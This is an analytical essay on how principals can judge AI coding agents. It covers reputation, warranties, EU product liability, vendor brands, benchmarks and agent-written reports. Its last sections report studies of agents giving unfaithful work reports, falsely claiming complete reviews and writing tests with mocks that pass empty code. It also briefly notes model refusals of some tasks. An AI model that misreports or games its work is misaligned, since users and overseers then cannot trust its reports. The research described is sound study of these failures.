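Willison is uneasy about unread code partly because Claude Code, unlike a human team, has no professional reputation and "can't take accountability for what it's done". In the formula, the agent's own *π* is zero, because it earns no profit from the next job and loses no income if somebody finds a security hole three months later.

The agent doesn't benefit from the saving *s* either. A human contractor who skips the security work can go home early or take on another client, but an agent gains no free time. The formula therefore doesn't predict whether the agent will skimp or take care. That depends on its training, and training that rewards passing tests can still produce work that looks like skimping.

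One reply to Willison is that the company selling the agent has a reputation even if the agent does not. *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* (Tadelis, 2001) models businesses whose names survive changes of owner. A name gains value after good work and loses it after bad work. Because owners can sell the name, even one who is about to leave has a reason to protect it. Similarly, AI models are replaced while the vendor's name lasts, and the vendor can change how it trains the next model.

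The vendor may have more to lose from hidden faults than a single contractor does, because its agent repeats the same mistakes for many customers. If 10,000 customers receive code with the same kind of hole and each has a 0.1% chance of discovering it, the chance that at least one does is above 99.99%. Researchers also publish security comparisons that can embarrass a vendor. Klein and Leffler note that a firm with growing sales needs a smaller premium to stay honest, since it has more future business to lose.

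When one customer discovers a flaw, the vendor loses little unless others hear of it and change their plans. The customer may quietly fix the flaw or blame their own instructions. A vendor also cares about its results across millions of jobs, so it can accept a failure rate that is disastrous for the few customers affected. It can also skimp by using less computation on each job, and few customers will notice if the features still work and only the hidden quality suffers.

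Users can also switch to another agent, often in an afternoon, which is much easier than replacing a team of engineers. This puts pressure on vendors to fix the failures that users see. But a principal who never learns about a security hole has no reason to switch, and one who does learn about it gains nothing by switching if the rival agents are just as likely to leave such holes. Easy switching also pushes prices down towards cost, which reduces the profit that, in Klein and Leffler's argument, the seller is afraid to lose.

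Training may make an agent careful even if it has no fear of loss. Klein and Leffler assume, for simplicity, that managers don't value honesty. Olken's lecture describes a model by Jean Tirole in which some suppliers always do good work, some always do bad work, and only the rest respond to incentives. A well-trained agent might be like the first group. Its care would not depend on the chance of detection, so it would extend to security and technical debt, where reputation gives the least protection.

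Fear of loss can also undermine care, at least in people. Kuwabara's *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?* cites research in which enforcing cooperation with contracts or sanctions weakened people's own motivation, so they became less trustworthy once the enforcement stopped. But Kuwabara's experiments with simulated online markets found that reputation systems could strengthen trustworthiness. These findings don't show how a trained model behaves, but they do show that good conduct need not rest on punishment alone.

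The principal can't see whether the training worked. An honest supplier and a calculating one do the same work when the customer can check it, so good results on that work don't distinguish them. A vendor can say its agent is conscientious whether or not it is. Even a conscientious agent will leave in a flaw it lacks the skill to recognise.

Willison is right that the agent itself has no reputation to lose. But a human team's reputation is also a weak safeguard against faults that nobody is likely to discover, so the difference between the two is smaller here than it seems. Reputation is a stronger safeguard if colleagues regularly read the team's code, because they are then more likely to find the faults.

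### Warranties, payment by result and insurance

A principal can ask for a stake that does not depend on reputation. If the seller also has to pay a penalty *L* when the customer discovers a fault, the condition becomes:

*s* ≤ *d* × (*L* + *δπ*/(1 − *δ*))

For the contractor who saves 20 by neglecting security and has a 1% chance of being found out, *L* has to be at least 1,910. That is 191 times his profit on the job, so he would be unlikely to agree to it unless he was very sure of his work.

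For the same reason, a warranty can be a signal of quality. Suppose a vendor promises to pay 1,000 if the customer finds a serious fault within a year, and customers will pay 50 more for work with this warranty. If customers find every such fault, a good vendor whose agent leaves one in 2% of jobs expects to pay out 20 per job and gains 30. A poor vendor with faults in 20% of jobs expects to pay out 200 and loses 150, so only the good vendor will offer the warranty. But if customers find only one fault in a hundred, the expected payments fall to 0.2 and 2, and both vendors can profitably offer the warranty, so customers can infer almost nothing from it.

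Warranties have other gaps. Shapiro gives the example of a washing machine with a one-year guarantee that the customer expects to last ten years, so the maker can still cut quality in the other nine. Klein and Leffler add that guarantees cost money to write and enforce, so the seller's fear of losing customers may be the cheapest way of "guaranteeing the guarantee". With software, the customer or another agent may also edit the code after delivery, and the vendor can then blame the fault on that edit.

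Payment by result gives the seller a stake in whatever the contract counts as a result. If the contract pays for a working feature, the seller has no more reason than before to make it secure. The principal can improve on this by temporarily withholding part of the fee. In the earlier example, where unsound changes failed after six months on average, a six-month delay would be long enough to expose 63% of them, but very few security holes.

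An insurer has claims data from many customers and loses money if it misjudges a vendor. If it has studied the vendor's past claims and still offers cheap cover, that is some evidence of quality. But cover also reduces what the vendor would lose, unless the vendor's premiums rise after a claim. Claims data also include only losses that somebody discovered and traced to the software.

### Liability for defective software in the European Union

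The law can impose a stake that sellers would not offer voluntarily. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even when they are not at fault, and it counts software as a product. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 rules it replaces end on 9 December, as Cleary Gottlieb's *EU Product Liability Reform* notes, and the British regime is unchanged for now.

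The preamble makes clear that the European Union counts AI systems and software used over the internet as products. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect, so a program that is merely useless or badly written is not defective on that ground. A security weakness can make a product defective, but the injured person gets compensation only for certain kinds of harm.

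| Harm from faulty software | Compensation under the Directive |
|---|---|
| Death, injury or medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to a private person's property | Yes, unless the property is used only for work |
| Destruction of private photographs | Yes |
| Destruction of a company's database | No |
| Lost sales while a shop is offline | No |
| A leak of personal data | Not by itself, though data protection law may apply |
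| Higher costs for later changes | No |

For the harms it covers, the Directive addresses some of the problems that weaken reputation. Claimants normally must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and it must presume a defect or a causal link if proving one is excessively difficult for technical reasons and the claimant shows that it is likely. Claimants have three years to sue once they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The right to compensation generally expires after ten years, far longer than most warranties last. A manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person.

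It can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge at the time. Countries may drop this defence. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, nine countries had chosen to keep it by August 2026, while Finland's draft law left it out. The Directive takes effect through national laws. By then, Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had adopted theirs, and eight other countries had published bills.

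The Directive may add to the risk for a business that accepts an agent's code unread. If the business sells an app under its own name, it is the manufacturer, whoever or whatever wrote the code. A customer injured by the app can claim against the business, which cannot reduce that liability by blaming a third party. It is less clear whether the agent's vendor would also be liable. The Directive covers makers of defective components, but its preamble says that product liability should not apply to the mere source code of software.

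Liability of this kind gives every manufacturer a reason to take more care, but it doesn't help a principal choose between manufacturers. Good and bad ones face the same rules, so a manufacturer's liability has a likelihood ratio of 1. A warranty that goes beyond the legal minimum is more informative, if the principal would notice the faults it covers.

The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal for an AI Liability Directive. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps this left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies involved in an AI system. By late October, lawmakers were split over bringing such rules back, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

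ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that the new Directive does not cover lost money. A business that loses money through an agent's mistake therefore has to rely on its contract and on other national law. The contract may offer little protection. JPMorgan, according to the same source, makes the client bear the losses its AI agent causes.

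## Brand and benchmark rank: what a vendor's name predicts

A principal who tries a newly released agent has no track record for it, and other customers have had no time to form an opinion, but he does know who makes it. A brand carries expectations from one product or version to the next, so he may trust this year's agent because last year's worked well. He may also look up the new model's position in a benchmark ranking. Either way he is extrapolating, from an old product to a new one or from the benchmark tasks to a job they didn't include.

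### How a name carries expectations

Umbrella branding is the use of one name for several products. *Umbrella Branding as a Signal of New Product Quality* (Birger Wernerfelt, 1988) explains why buyers may reasonably trust a new product because of an old one. A firm that launches a product under an established name puts the old product's sales at risk, since buyers who find either product bad will think worse of both. A firm that knows its new product is bad would therefore do better to give it a different name. However, the firm loses sales this way only over faults that customers discover.

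A name can also be informative because one vendor's products have causes in common, such as the same engineers, training data and internal tests. Suppose coding agents fail on 10% of jobs on average, and a vendor's last agent failed on 4%. A simple estimate for its next agent is:

expected failure rate = average rate + *ρ* × (last agent's rate − average rate)

Here *ρ* measures how alike one vendor's agents are, from 0 (no more alike than agents from different vendors) to 1 (identical). If *ρ* is 0.8, the principal should expect the new agent to fail on 5.2% of jobs. If *ρ* is 0.2, he should expect 8.8%, because the old agent's success then has little effect on the estimate.

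Some evidence suggests that vendors differ in lasting ways. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) cites tests by Veracode, a code security company, in which Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 51%, 50% and 52% of the tasks, while OpenAI's models did so in around 30%. The older Claude models did about as badly as the newest, so the figures fit a stable difference between vendors better than a recent decline in Claude's code, although the article presents them as a sign of decline.

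Other evidence suggests that a principal can learn little about a vendor's next version from its earlier ones. In Endor Labs' tests, the share of tasks that Claude Fable solved securely nearly doubled between versions 5.0 and 5.1, so anyone who judged 5.1 by 5.0 would have greatly underestimated how often it solved tasks securely.

A brand name also may not identify the model doing the work. Endor Labs tested Claude Opus 4.6 inside Cursor, another company's coding product. If users later switch to another model, much of what produced those results is gone, though the product is still called Cursor.

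### Reverts by vendor

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compares vendors on real projects. It covers 37,623 pull requests opened in public repositories between December 2024 and July 2025, 33,596 from five coding agents and 4,027 from people. Kraishan checked whether 26,283 merged changes were reverted within 90 days.

| Author | Merged changes | Followed by a revert |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
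| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
| People | 3,035 | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin had odds of a revert that differed from the human level by more than chance would readily explain. With 267 changes from Claude Code, the data are compatible with odds anywhere from 40% below the human level to 36% above it.

The vendor's name did help predict whether a change would last. At these rates, 1,000 merged changes from Codex would include 61 reverts, and 1,000 from Devin would include 145. Codex would account for 52% of the changes that lasted in the combined pool and 30% of those that did not, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8, which is slightly more informative than the passing tests in the first section's example. Kraishan concludes that "vendor identity is the variable that matters", because the vendors differed from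 each other more than agents as a group differed from people.

That conclusion is too strong, because users chose which agent got which job. Suppose two equally good agents each have 5% of their easy changes reverted and 20% of their hard ones. If nine in ten of the first agent's jobs are easy, its overall rate is 6.5%. If four in ten of the second agent's jobs are easy, its rate is 14%. These invented figures nearly reproduce the gap between Codex and Devin without any difference in quality.

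The changes also came from different repositories. Kraishan drew the human changes from 810 repositories that also contained agents' work, but only 9,750 of the agents' pull requests came from those repositories. So at least 8,000 of the Codex changes in the table must have come from other repositories, and some projects revert changes more readily than others. The statistical tests also do not cluster the changes by repository, so they probably overstate how certain the differences are.

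The measure of a revert is rough too. For each change, Kraishan took the file it edited most and searched that file's later history for descriptions that read like a revert. As the paper describes it, this method does not establish that the revert undid that change. In a busy file, it may have undone somebody else's, which could make any author who works on busy files look careless.

Even with perfect data, the best vendor would depend on what the principal wanted. Kraishan also searched the added code for patterns that often indicate a security problem, such as a password written directly into a program. These appeared in 9.5% of Claude Code's pull requests, 4.6% of people's and 1.6% of Cursor's. Yet Claude Code's pull requests had the fewest later edits per changed line.

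Pull request size probably explains much of both results. The median Claude Code pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people, so it had more lines in which a suspicious pattern could appear. Larger changes also lower the rate of later edits per changed line. For example, three later edits to a file are 5.8 per 100 changed lines after a 52-line change, but only 0.6 after a 495-line change.

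These findings describe agents from July 2025 or earlier, and the vendors have since replaced the underlying models several times. The study is reasonable evidence that vendors can differ a lot, but it is a poor guide to which one to choose now.

### A general rank and a particular job

Rankings keep up with new models much better than studies of merged code do. One of the best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI. It combines many benchmarks by estimating a capability *C* for each model and a difficulty *D* for each benchmark, so that the scores fit this curve as closely as possible:

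expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

The number *a* describes how sharply a benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The method can compare models that never took the same tests, but it gives each model one capability number to cover all kinds of work. A model that is unusually good at mathematics and mediocre at programming gets a number between its levels in the two.

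Epoch also calculates the index for separate fields, where models can rank differently. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the overall index with 166 points, two more than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra also set a record of 170 in mathematics, but on software engineering benchmarks it scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167. A principal who chose a coding agent by overall rank would therefore have picked the model that scored lower on software engineering.

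A three-point gap is small. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the overall scores of the same two models had risen to 169 and 166 by late October. Scores that change this much within weeks can't support fine distinctions between models.

Epoch has also tested models on its own work. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and research project design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

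Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Epoch graded the results against the requirements it sets for its staff. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to AI. Astra and Fable 5.1 both averaged 65%, and Epoch would have rejected or revised their work on every task if a person had submitted it.

In a pilot experiment on other AI models, Astra set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models. A reader who knew only that Astra was at the top of the index would have had little reason to doubt the experiment.

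In November, Epoch reported on newer versions in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) and found that none of six models met the standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tied at the top of the index, but on Epoch's tasks Astra averaged 65% and Fable 82%.

| Models | General index | Particular work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, at Astra's launch | 166 and 164 | Software benchmarks: 164 and 167 |
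| The same two in October | 169 and 166 | Epoch's tasks: 65% and 65% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 in November | Roughly tied | Epoch's tasks: 65% and 82% |

So the October leader on the index only tied at work, and the November models that tied on the index performed very differently at work. Some of this could be luck, since a dozen or so tasks with one attempt each leave a wide margin of error. The tasks also represent a research group's work, most of which isn't programming. Hong and colleagues found that models generally did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on tasks that called for judgement, so a software company that ran the same exercise might rank the models differently.

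*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, by Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports a similar result on another test. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields, from chip design to law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 19.3% and Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%, yet the article's subtitle calls Astra "bad at SWE" (software engineering). Both can be true because, if the 11 fields count equally, a model that falls 20 points behind in software loses less than two points overall.

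The ranking also depends on how the scorer treats refusals. Both models sometimes decline tasks in cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment for safety reasons. Kan and colleagues count these refusals as failures in their main ranking. They also publish a second ranking that leaves out those three fields and gives partial credit elsewhere. They think either ranking could be called correct. A refusal is a failure for a principal who needs security work but doesn't matter to one who builds accounting software.

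Rankings still help narrow the choice. A model 20 points below the leader on Epoch's index is unlikely to be the best coding agent, whatever its strengths. Among the top few, the principal should look for a benchmark close to his own job, though METR's study found that maintainers reject many patches that pass a benchmark's tests.

### One name for several products

A benchmark score applies to the configuration that was tested. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, found that GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1's score at about 40% lower cost. Astra cost $7.09 a task, which implies nearly $12 for Fable. Both ran at maximum effort, the setting that uses the most computation, and Fable ran inside Claude Code. A customer who uses a cheaper setting, or the same model in another product, should not expect the same result.

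Less visible settings also affect scores. Epoch AI ran a model 16 times on a benchmark and got an average of 55%, but could not reproduce a score published elsewhere. It attributed the difference to settings such as the wording of the instructions, which the people who run benchmarks often don't report.

Even a customer who never changes a setting may get a different product from one day to the next. The vendor decides which servers handle a request, how much the model reasons by default and what hidden instructions to add to each job. It can change any of these without changing the model's name. Anthropic has published unusually detailed accounts of two periods when such changes made its models' work worse.

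The first began on 5 August 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a routing error that sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for a version that could handle much longer texts. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made it much more common, and it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August.

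About 30% of Claude Code's users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some users were affected more than others, because once a request reached a wrong server, the user's following requests were likely to go there too. The frequency of the error also depended on where customers bought access. On Amazon's cloud service it never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's it was even rarer. Two customers using the same model could therefore reach opposite conclusions about it.

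In late August Anthropic introduced two more faults. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. The other sometimes excluded the most likely next word from a model's options.

The second decline, in spring 2026, had different causes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes to the product around the model. On 4 March the company lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium, because long pauses had made the program seem frozen. On 26 March it tried to save computation by deleting the model's old reasoning when a user returned after an hour's break. A bug repeated the deletion at every later step, so the agent kept working without its record of why it had made earlier choices. On 16 April the company added an instruction that limited the model's text between actions to 25 words,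 and one broader test later showed a 3% drop in performance.

Willison noted at the time that the models had not changed. Developers who used them directly through Anthropic's API had no problem, so repeated benchmark runs through the API would have shown no decline.

### How long the causes took to establish

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First harmful change | 5 August | 4 March |
| Anthropic starts investigating | Late August | Early March |
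| Last known cause dealt with | 12 September | 20 April |
| Public explanation | 17 September | 23 April |
| First change to explanation | 43 days | 50 days |

The date of 12 September comes from Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), where the company announced that it had found the causes and taken measures against each.

Users noticed problems long before anyone could explain them. In both cases, Anthropic found it hard to distinguish early complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and its own tests did not show the problem. The 2025 tests missed it partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. In 2026, many employees were using a different build of Claude Code from the public one, and an unrelated experiment hid the deletion bug in most of their sessions. That bug had also passed human and automated code review and several kinds of test. Once Anthropic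 was looking for it, confirming the cause took more than a week.

A single customer has little chance of doing better by counting failures. Suppose an agent's failure rate rises from *p*₁ to *p*₂. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the principal needs roughly this many jobs from before the change and as many from after it:

7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

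Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 10% to 15% takes about 680 jobs on each side of the change. At 20 jobs a week, the principal would need 34 weeks on each side, and by then the vendor would probably have fixed the fault and released another model. Detecting a rise from 10% to 30% takes only about 60 jobs on each side, or three weeks. These figures assume that he notices every failure, so he would take far longer to detect a drop in quality that is hard to see.

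Vendors have millions of jobs to learn from, but they usually don't know which ones went badly. Privacy rules at Anthropic also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Users knew that the work had got worse, but only Anthropic could find out why.

Nolan reports that Anthropic initially implied nothing was wrong, and later defended some changes as responses to users' wishes. Anthropic maintains that it was open, and it had announced the lower default effort inside the product. Most users kept the new default even after several reminders. Some customers suspected that the company was secretly saving computing power, which it denies. Outsiders can't settle that question, and most of what the public knows about the causes comes from Anthropic.

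Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, based on defects, security problems and completed tasks. A principal could do something similar on a small scale by giving the agent the same set of jobs every week. This would reveal a large drop in whatever the jobs measure, and the principal would know that harder work hadn't caused it.

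### The same work under another label

A famous name may also change how people judge work that they can examine. In the classic experiment, described in *Influence of Beer Brand Identification on Taste Perception*, Allison and Uhl (1964) had regular beer drinkers rate unlabelled bottles and later the same brands with labels. Without labels, the drinkers could hardly tell the brands apart and did not favour their usual one. Ratings rose when the labels were on, and the drinkers then preferred their own brand.

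For code, the closest case is the pair of proposals to crewAI described earlier. An agent's deletion of two lines was not accepted, while a person's identical deletion was accepted within minutes. This single case compares an agent's name with a person's, not two vendors' names. Beer also differs from code because drinkers can taste everything they care about. A reviewer who cannot see whether a login page is secure has more reason to give some weight to who wrote it.

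A principal can reasonably give weight to a vendor's name as long as he counts it only once. Suppose he already trusts a vendor, and a colleague tells him that its agent's latest change looks excellent. If the colleague's opinion is based largely on the vendor's name, the principal is counting the name twice. He can avoid this by removing names before asking for an opinion. To compare two agents, he can give both the same job and have someone judge the results labeled only A and B.

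A model's reputation among users can also depend on things other than the quality of its work. Kan and colleagues noticed that people on social media praised Google's Gemini 4 Neon and disparaged GPT-6.2 Astra, although Neon scored 10.1% on their benchmark and Astra 19.3%. They suspect that such opinions mostly reflect how pleasant a model is to work with. They sell research and have a benchmark to promote, so they have an interest in this explanation. But a principal who never reads the code has little to judge by except how the agent behaves in conversation.

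### Which scores vendors publish

Vendors choose which results to advertise. If a new model is exactly as good as its main rival, and the higher score on each of ten benchmarks is a coin flip, the new model has a 94.5% chance of winning at least three. A vendor that publishes only wins can therefore nearly always advertise three, even when its model is no better than the rival.

Suppose a vendor runs ten benchmarks and advertises three that its model won. If the model is better than its rival and wins each benchmark with a probability of 80%, it will almost certainly win at least three. A model that only equals its rival, and wins each with a probability of 50%, will also win at least three 94.5% of the time, so the three advertised wins have a likelihood ratio of only 1.06. If the vendor had promised in advance to publish all ten results, eight or more wins would have a ratio of about 12,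 because the better model achieves this 68% of the time and the equal one 5.5%.

Vendors can also choose which version of a model gets a published score. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors ask a question, compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one. Hiding the names removes the label effect but does not stop this selection. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few large vendors could test many versions there in private and publish only the best one's score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

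Luck alone would make the highest-scoring of many versions look better than it is. If ten equally good versions are each scored with a random error of 10 points (one standard deviation), the highest score will on average be 15 points above their true level, and with 27 versions it will be 20 points above. New votes after the release gradually remove this error, but not the advantage of having picked the version that best suits the site's visitors, who may care about different things from a principal with a payment system.

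A model's name can also connect a score to the wrong product, as happened with Llama 4. Meta advertised the high rank of an experimental version of its Maverick model that was tuned for conversation. The version that people could download was different and later ranked far lower.

A published score can mislead even when nobody has cherry-picked it, because the benchmark itself may be faulty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examined the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. The company had recommended it after finding serious problems in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark used in METR's study. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and five experienced engineers reviewed each one. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of all the tasks are broken. Some have tests that reject correct solutions or enforce unstated requirements, and others have tests that let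 incomplete work pass.

The top score on this benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least 10 of those 80 points came from broken tasks. OpenAI no longer recommends the benchmark.

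## Documentation, tests and progress reports written by the agent

Along with code, an agent usually writes documentation, tests, descriptions of its changes and a final report. When people wrote these, a principal could use them to judge an unfamiliar author, because writing them took time, which careful authors were more willing to spend. An agent can produce them in minutes, whether it has done the job well or badly.

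### Why a tidy repository used to mean something

In his 1973 article *Job Market Signaling*, the economist Michael Spence asked why employers might pay more for educated workers even if education taught them nothing useful. His answer was that able people find education less costly, so they are more likely to get it. The same reasoning applies to a repository with a clear history, good documentation and many tests. It separates careful authors from careless ones only if:

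cost to a careful author < benefit of a tidy repository < cost to a careless author

Suppose a tidy repository brings its author extra work worth five days of labour. A careful author can produce one in two days because she made her changes in small steps and knows what each part of the program should do. A careless author would need ten days because he would have to work out what he did and untangle the code before he could test it. Tidying gains her three days and would lose him five, so only she does it, and a principal who sees a tidy repository can infer that its author is careful.

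Suppose that an agent can do the same work for either author in half an hour. Both authors then gain nearly five days, so both have tidy repositories and the principal learns nothing from the tidiness. Changing the benefit would not help, because tidying takes both authors the same time, and any benefit that makes it worthwhile for one makes it worthwhile for the other. Making it slower for both would not help either. If tidying took three days, both would still do it, and if it took six, neither would.

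In practice, a tidy repository was never perfect evidence of a careful author. Suppose that 80% of careful authors and 20% of careless ones used to have tidy repositories. The likelihood ratio was 4, so seeing a tidy repository raised a principal's confidence that the author was careful from 50% to 80%. If agents have raised these shares to 98% and 95%, the ratio is 1.03 and the principal's confidence rises only to 51%. An untidy repository would still be evidence of a careless author, but the principal would rarely see one.

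A hundred commits, a good introductory document and automated tests used to convince Willison that somebody had put a lot of care into a project. He can now generate all of that in half an hour, and he can't tell the result from a project that received real attention, even among his own projects.

Instead, he values evidence that somebody has used the software. He would much rather have a vibe-coded tool that its author has used every day for two weeks than one that an agent has just produced. An agent can't shorten those two weeks by writing code faster. But use mostly reveals visible quality, and an agent can generate a claim that people use the tool as easily as it generates the rest of the documentation.

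Documentation and tests can still be useful even if they no longer reveal anything about the author. A test that catches a bug is worth having no matter who wrote it. But the number of tests and the fact that they pass don't show that they would catch a bug. To test an online shop, for example, an agent might replace the payment service with a stand-in, called a mock, that always approves the payment, and then check that the shop reports an approved payment. Programmers often use mocks to avoid charging real cards, but this test would pass even if the code that contacts the real payment service were missing.

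A principal can find some empty tests without reading them by asking for a copy of the program with one feature deliberately broken and running the tests on it. If the tests all still pass, they do not adequately check that feature.

### Cover letters before and after language models

Job applications provide some of the best evidence of what happens when a signal that once took effort becomes easy to produce. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied programming jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers attach a short letter to each bid. They had a language model score how closely each letter responded to the job description, with less weight on general qualities such as good grammar. Letters copied almost word for word from the same worker's earlier applications lost their points for tailoring.

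Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, employers preferred tailored letters. A letter one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the bid by about $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. This preference made sense because, among the workers employers hired, those with letters one standard deviation more tailored were about five percentage points more likely to complete the job with a five-star rating. Effort explained much of this connection, since workers who spent longer on an application also tended to do the job better.

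In data from March 2024 onwards, the same improvement in a letter was worth only about $15 to employers. Letters no longer predicted whether a worker would complete the job with a five-star rating. Among applications written with the platform's own AI tool, those that workers had spent less time on had better letters.

The letters' scores varied more than before, but the differences no longer reflected how much effort a worker had made. Similarly, one agent-written repository may have much better documentation than another only because somebody asked for it.

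These effects were measured, although the researchers could see how well the job went only for workers who were hired. The effect on who gets hired is an estimate from a mathematical model, which Galdin and Silbert fitted to data from before ChatGPT and then used to simulate the same market without letters. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. More able workers tended to ask for more money, so they struggled to compete once they could no longer show their ability.

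That shift in hiring was simulated rather than observed. The simulation uses estimates of ability and assumes that letters have become worthless, whereas real employers still valued a better letter more than half as much as before. The simulation is therefore closer to a worst case than to a description of the market.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that after the same platform introduced the AI tool in April 2023, the correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%. It fell even for letters that workers had written without the tool, presumably because employers could not tell which letters those were, and so careful writers lost a way to stand out.

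Employers began to give more weight to workers' past ratings, whose correlation with replies rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues found no change in the number of hires or completed jobs over the following five months. Employers may have hired different people, but the steady number of completed jobs gives some reason to doubt that hiring became much worse. A principal who no longer trusts tidy repositories may likewise rely more on track records and familiar names, which would make it harder for a good new author to get a first job.

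### How often agents' reports are wrong

A final report contains specific claims, such as that all the tests pass or that the new version is running, so it remains informative if those claims are usually true. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real conversations between developers and agents against logs of the agents' actions. They called a claim unfaithful if the log contradicted or did not support it. Of the reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. The study's accuracy figures for an automatic detector imply that about a fifth of the individual claims were unfaithful.

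An unfaithful claim need not be a lie, and the rest of the report may be true. One agent combined two versions of a program, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported that it was done. But it had uploaded to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user wanted updated had not changed. Another agent reported that a new version was "deployed and healthy" when the healthy version was an older one. A third tested a plug-in against a mock of the program it was meant to work with, then assured the user that it would start without hanging, but it hung as soon as the user tried it.

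Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents, when challenged by a user, admitted were false or unsupported. Of these, 69% overstated what the work had achieved, while 13% misreported an action, a number or the result of a check. Users had to notice a problem before they could challenge it, so the sample probably contains too few claims about aspects of quality that users can't easily see. Even the problems users noticed took a median of three further user messages to resolve, and some took far more.

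Agents may be fairly reliable when they report whether they ran the tests. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a study of four coding agents, the two agents whose logs the author could analyse had run the tests before their final message in all 288 steps. The study still confirmed 13 exaggerated claims of success. The principal's bigger problem is that an agent may draw the wrong conclusion from a check it did run.

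Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested a simple kind of claim under controlled conditions. They asked 12 models to review sets of files, for example for security problems in a billing service. Each set was small enough for the model to hold in memory at once, and an agent got credit for a whole file if it had seen a single line unique to that file. Even so, the agents left at least one file unopened in 68% of 1,140 runs.

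The agents falsely claimed a complete review in 53% of these incomplete runs, did not mention the gap in 28%, and admitted it in about 20%. The table shows five of the 12 models.

| Model | Opened every file | Incomplete reviews with a false claim of completeness | Incomplete reviews that did not mention the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 74% | 2% |
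| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 58% | 37% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 10% | 66% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 74% | 9% |

If every agent that opened all the files also claimed to have done so, there would be 775 claims of a complete review, of which 366 (47%) would be true. A principal who saw such a claim should raise his confidence that the agent had opened every file from 32% to 47%, so the claim would still be more likely false than true.

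Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed 58% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. The researchers made the jobs long and scattered the evidence across many files because simpler jobs did not reliably produce false claims. The rates therefore apply to tedious work and probably overstate the problem for a small bug fix.

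When the researchers required an agent to use subagents, which are further agents that do part of the job and report back, it was more likely to open every file, but its reporting did not improve. When a review was still incomplete, the final report concealed this in at least 83% of cases for each of the six models tested. The main agent, like the principal, then has to rely on reports about work it did not do. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 may pass on subagents' claims "without verifying them".

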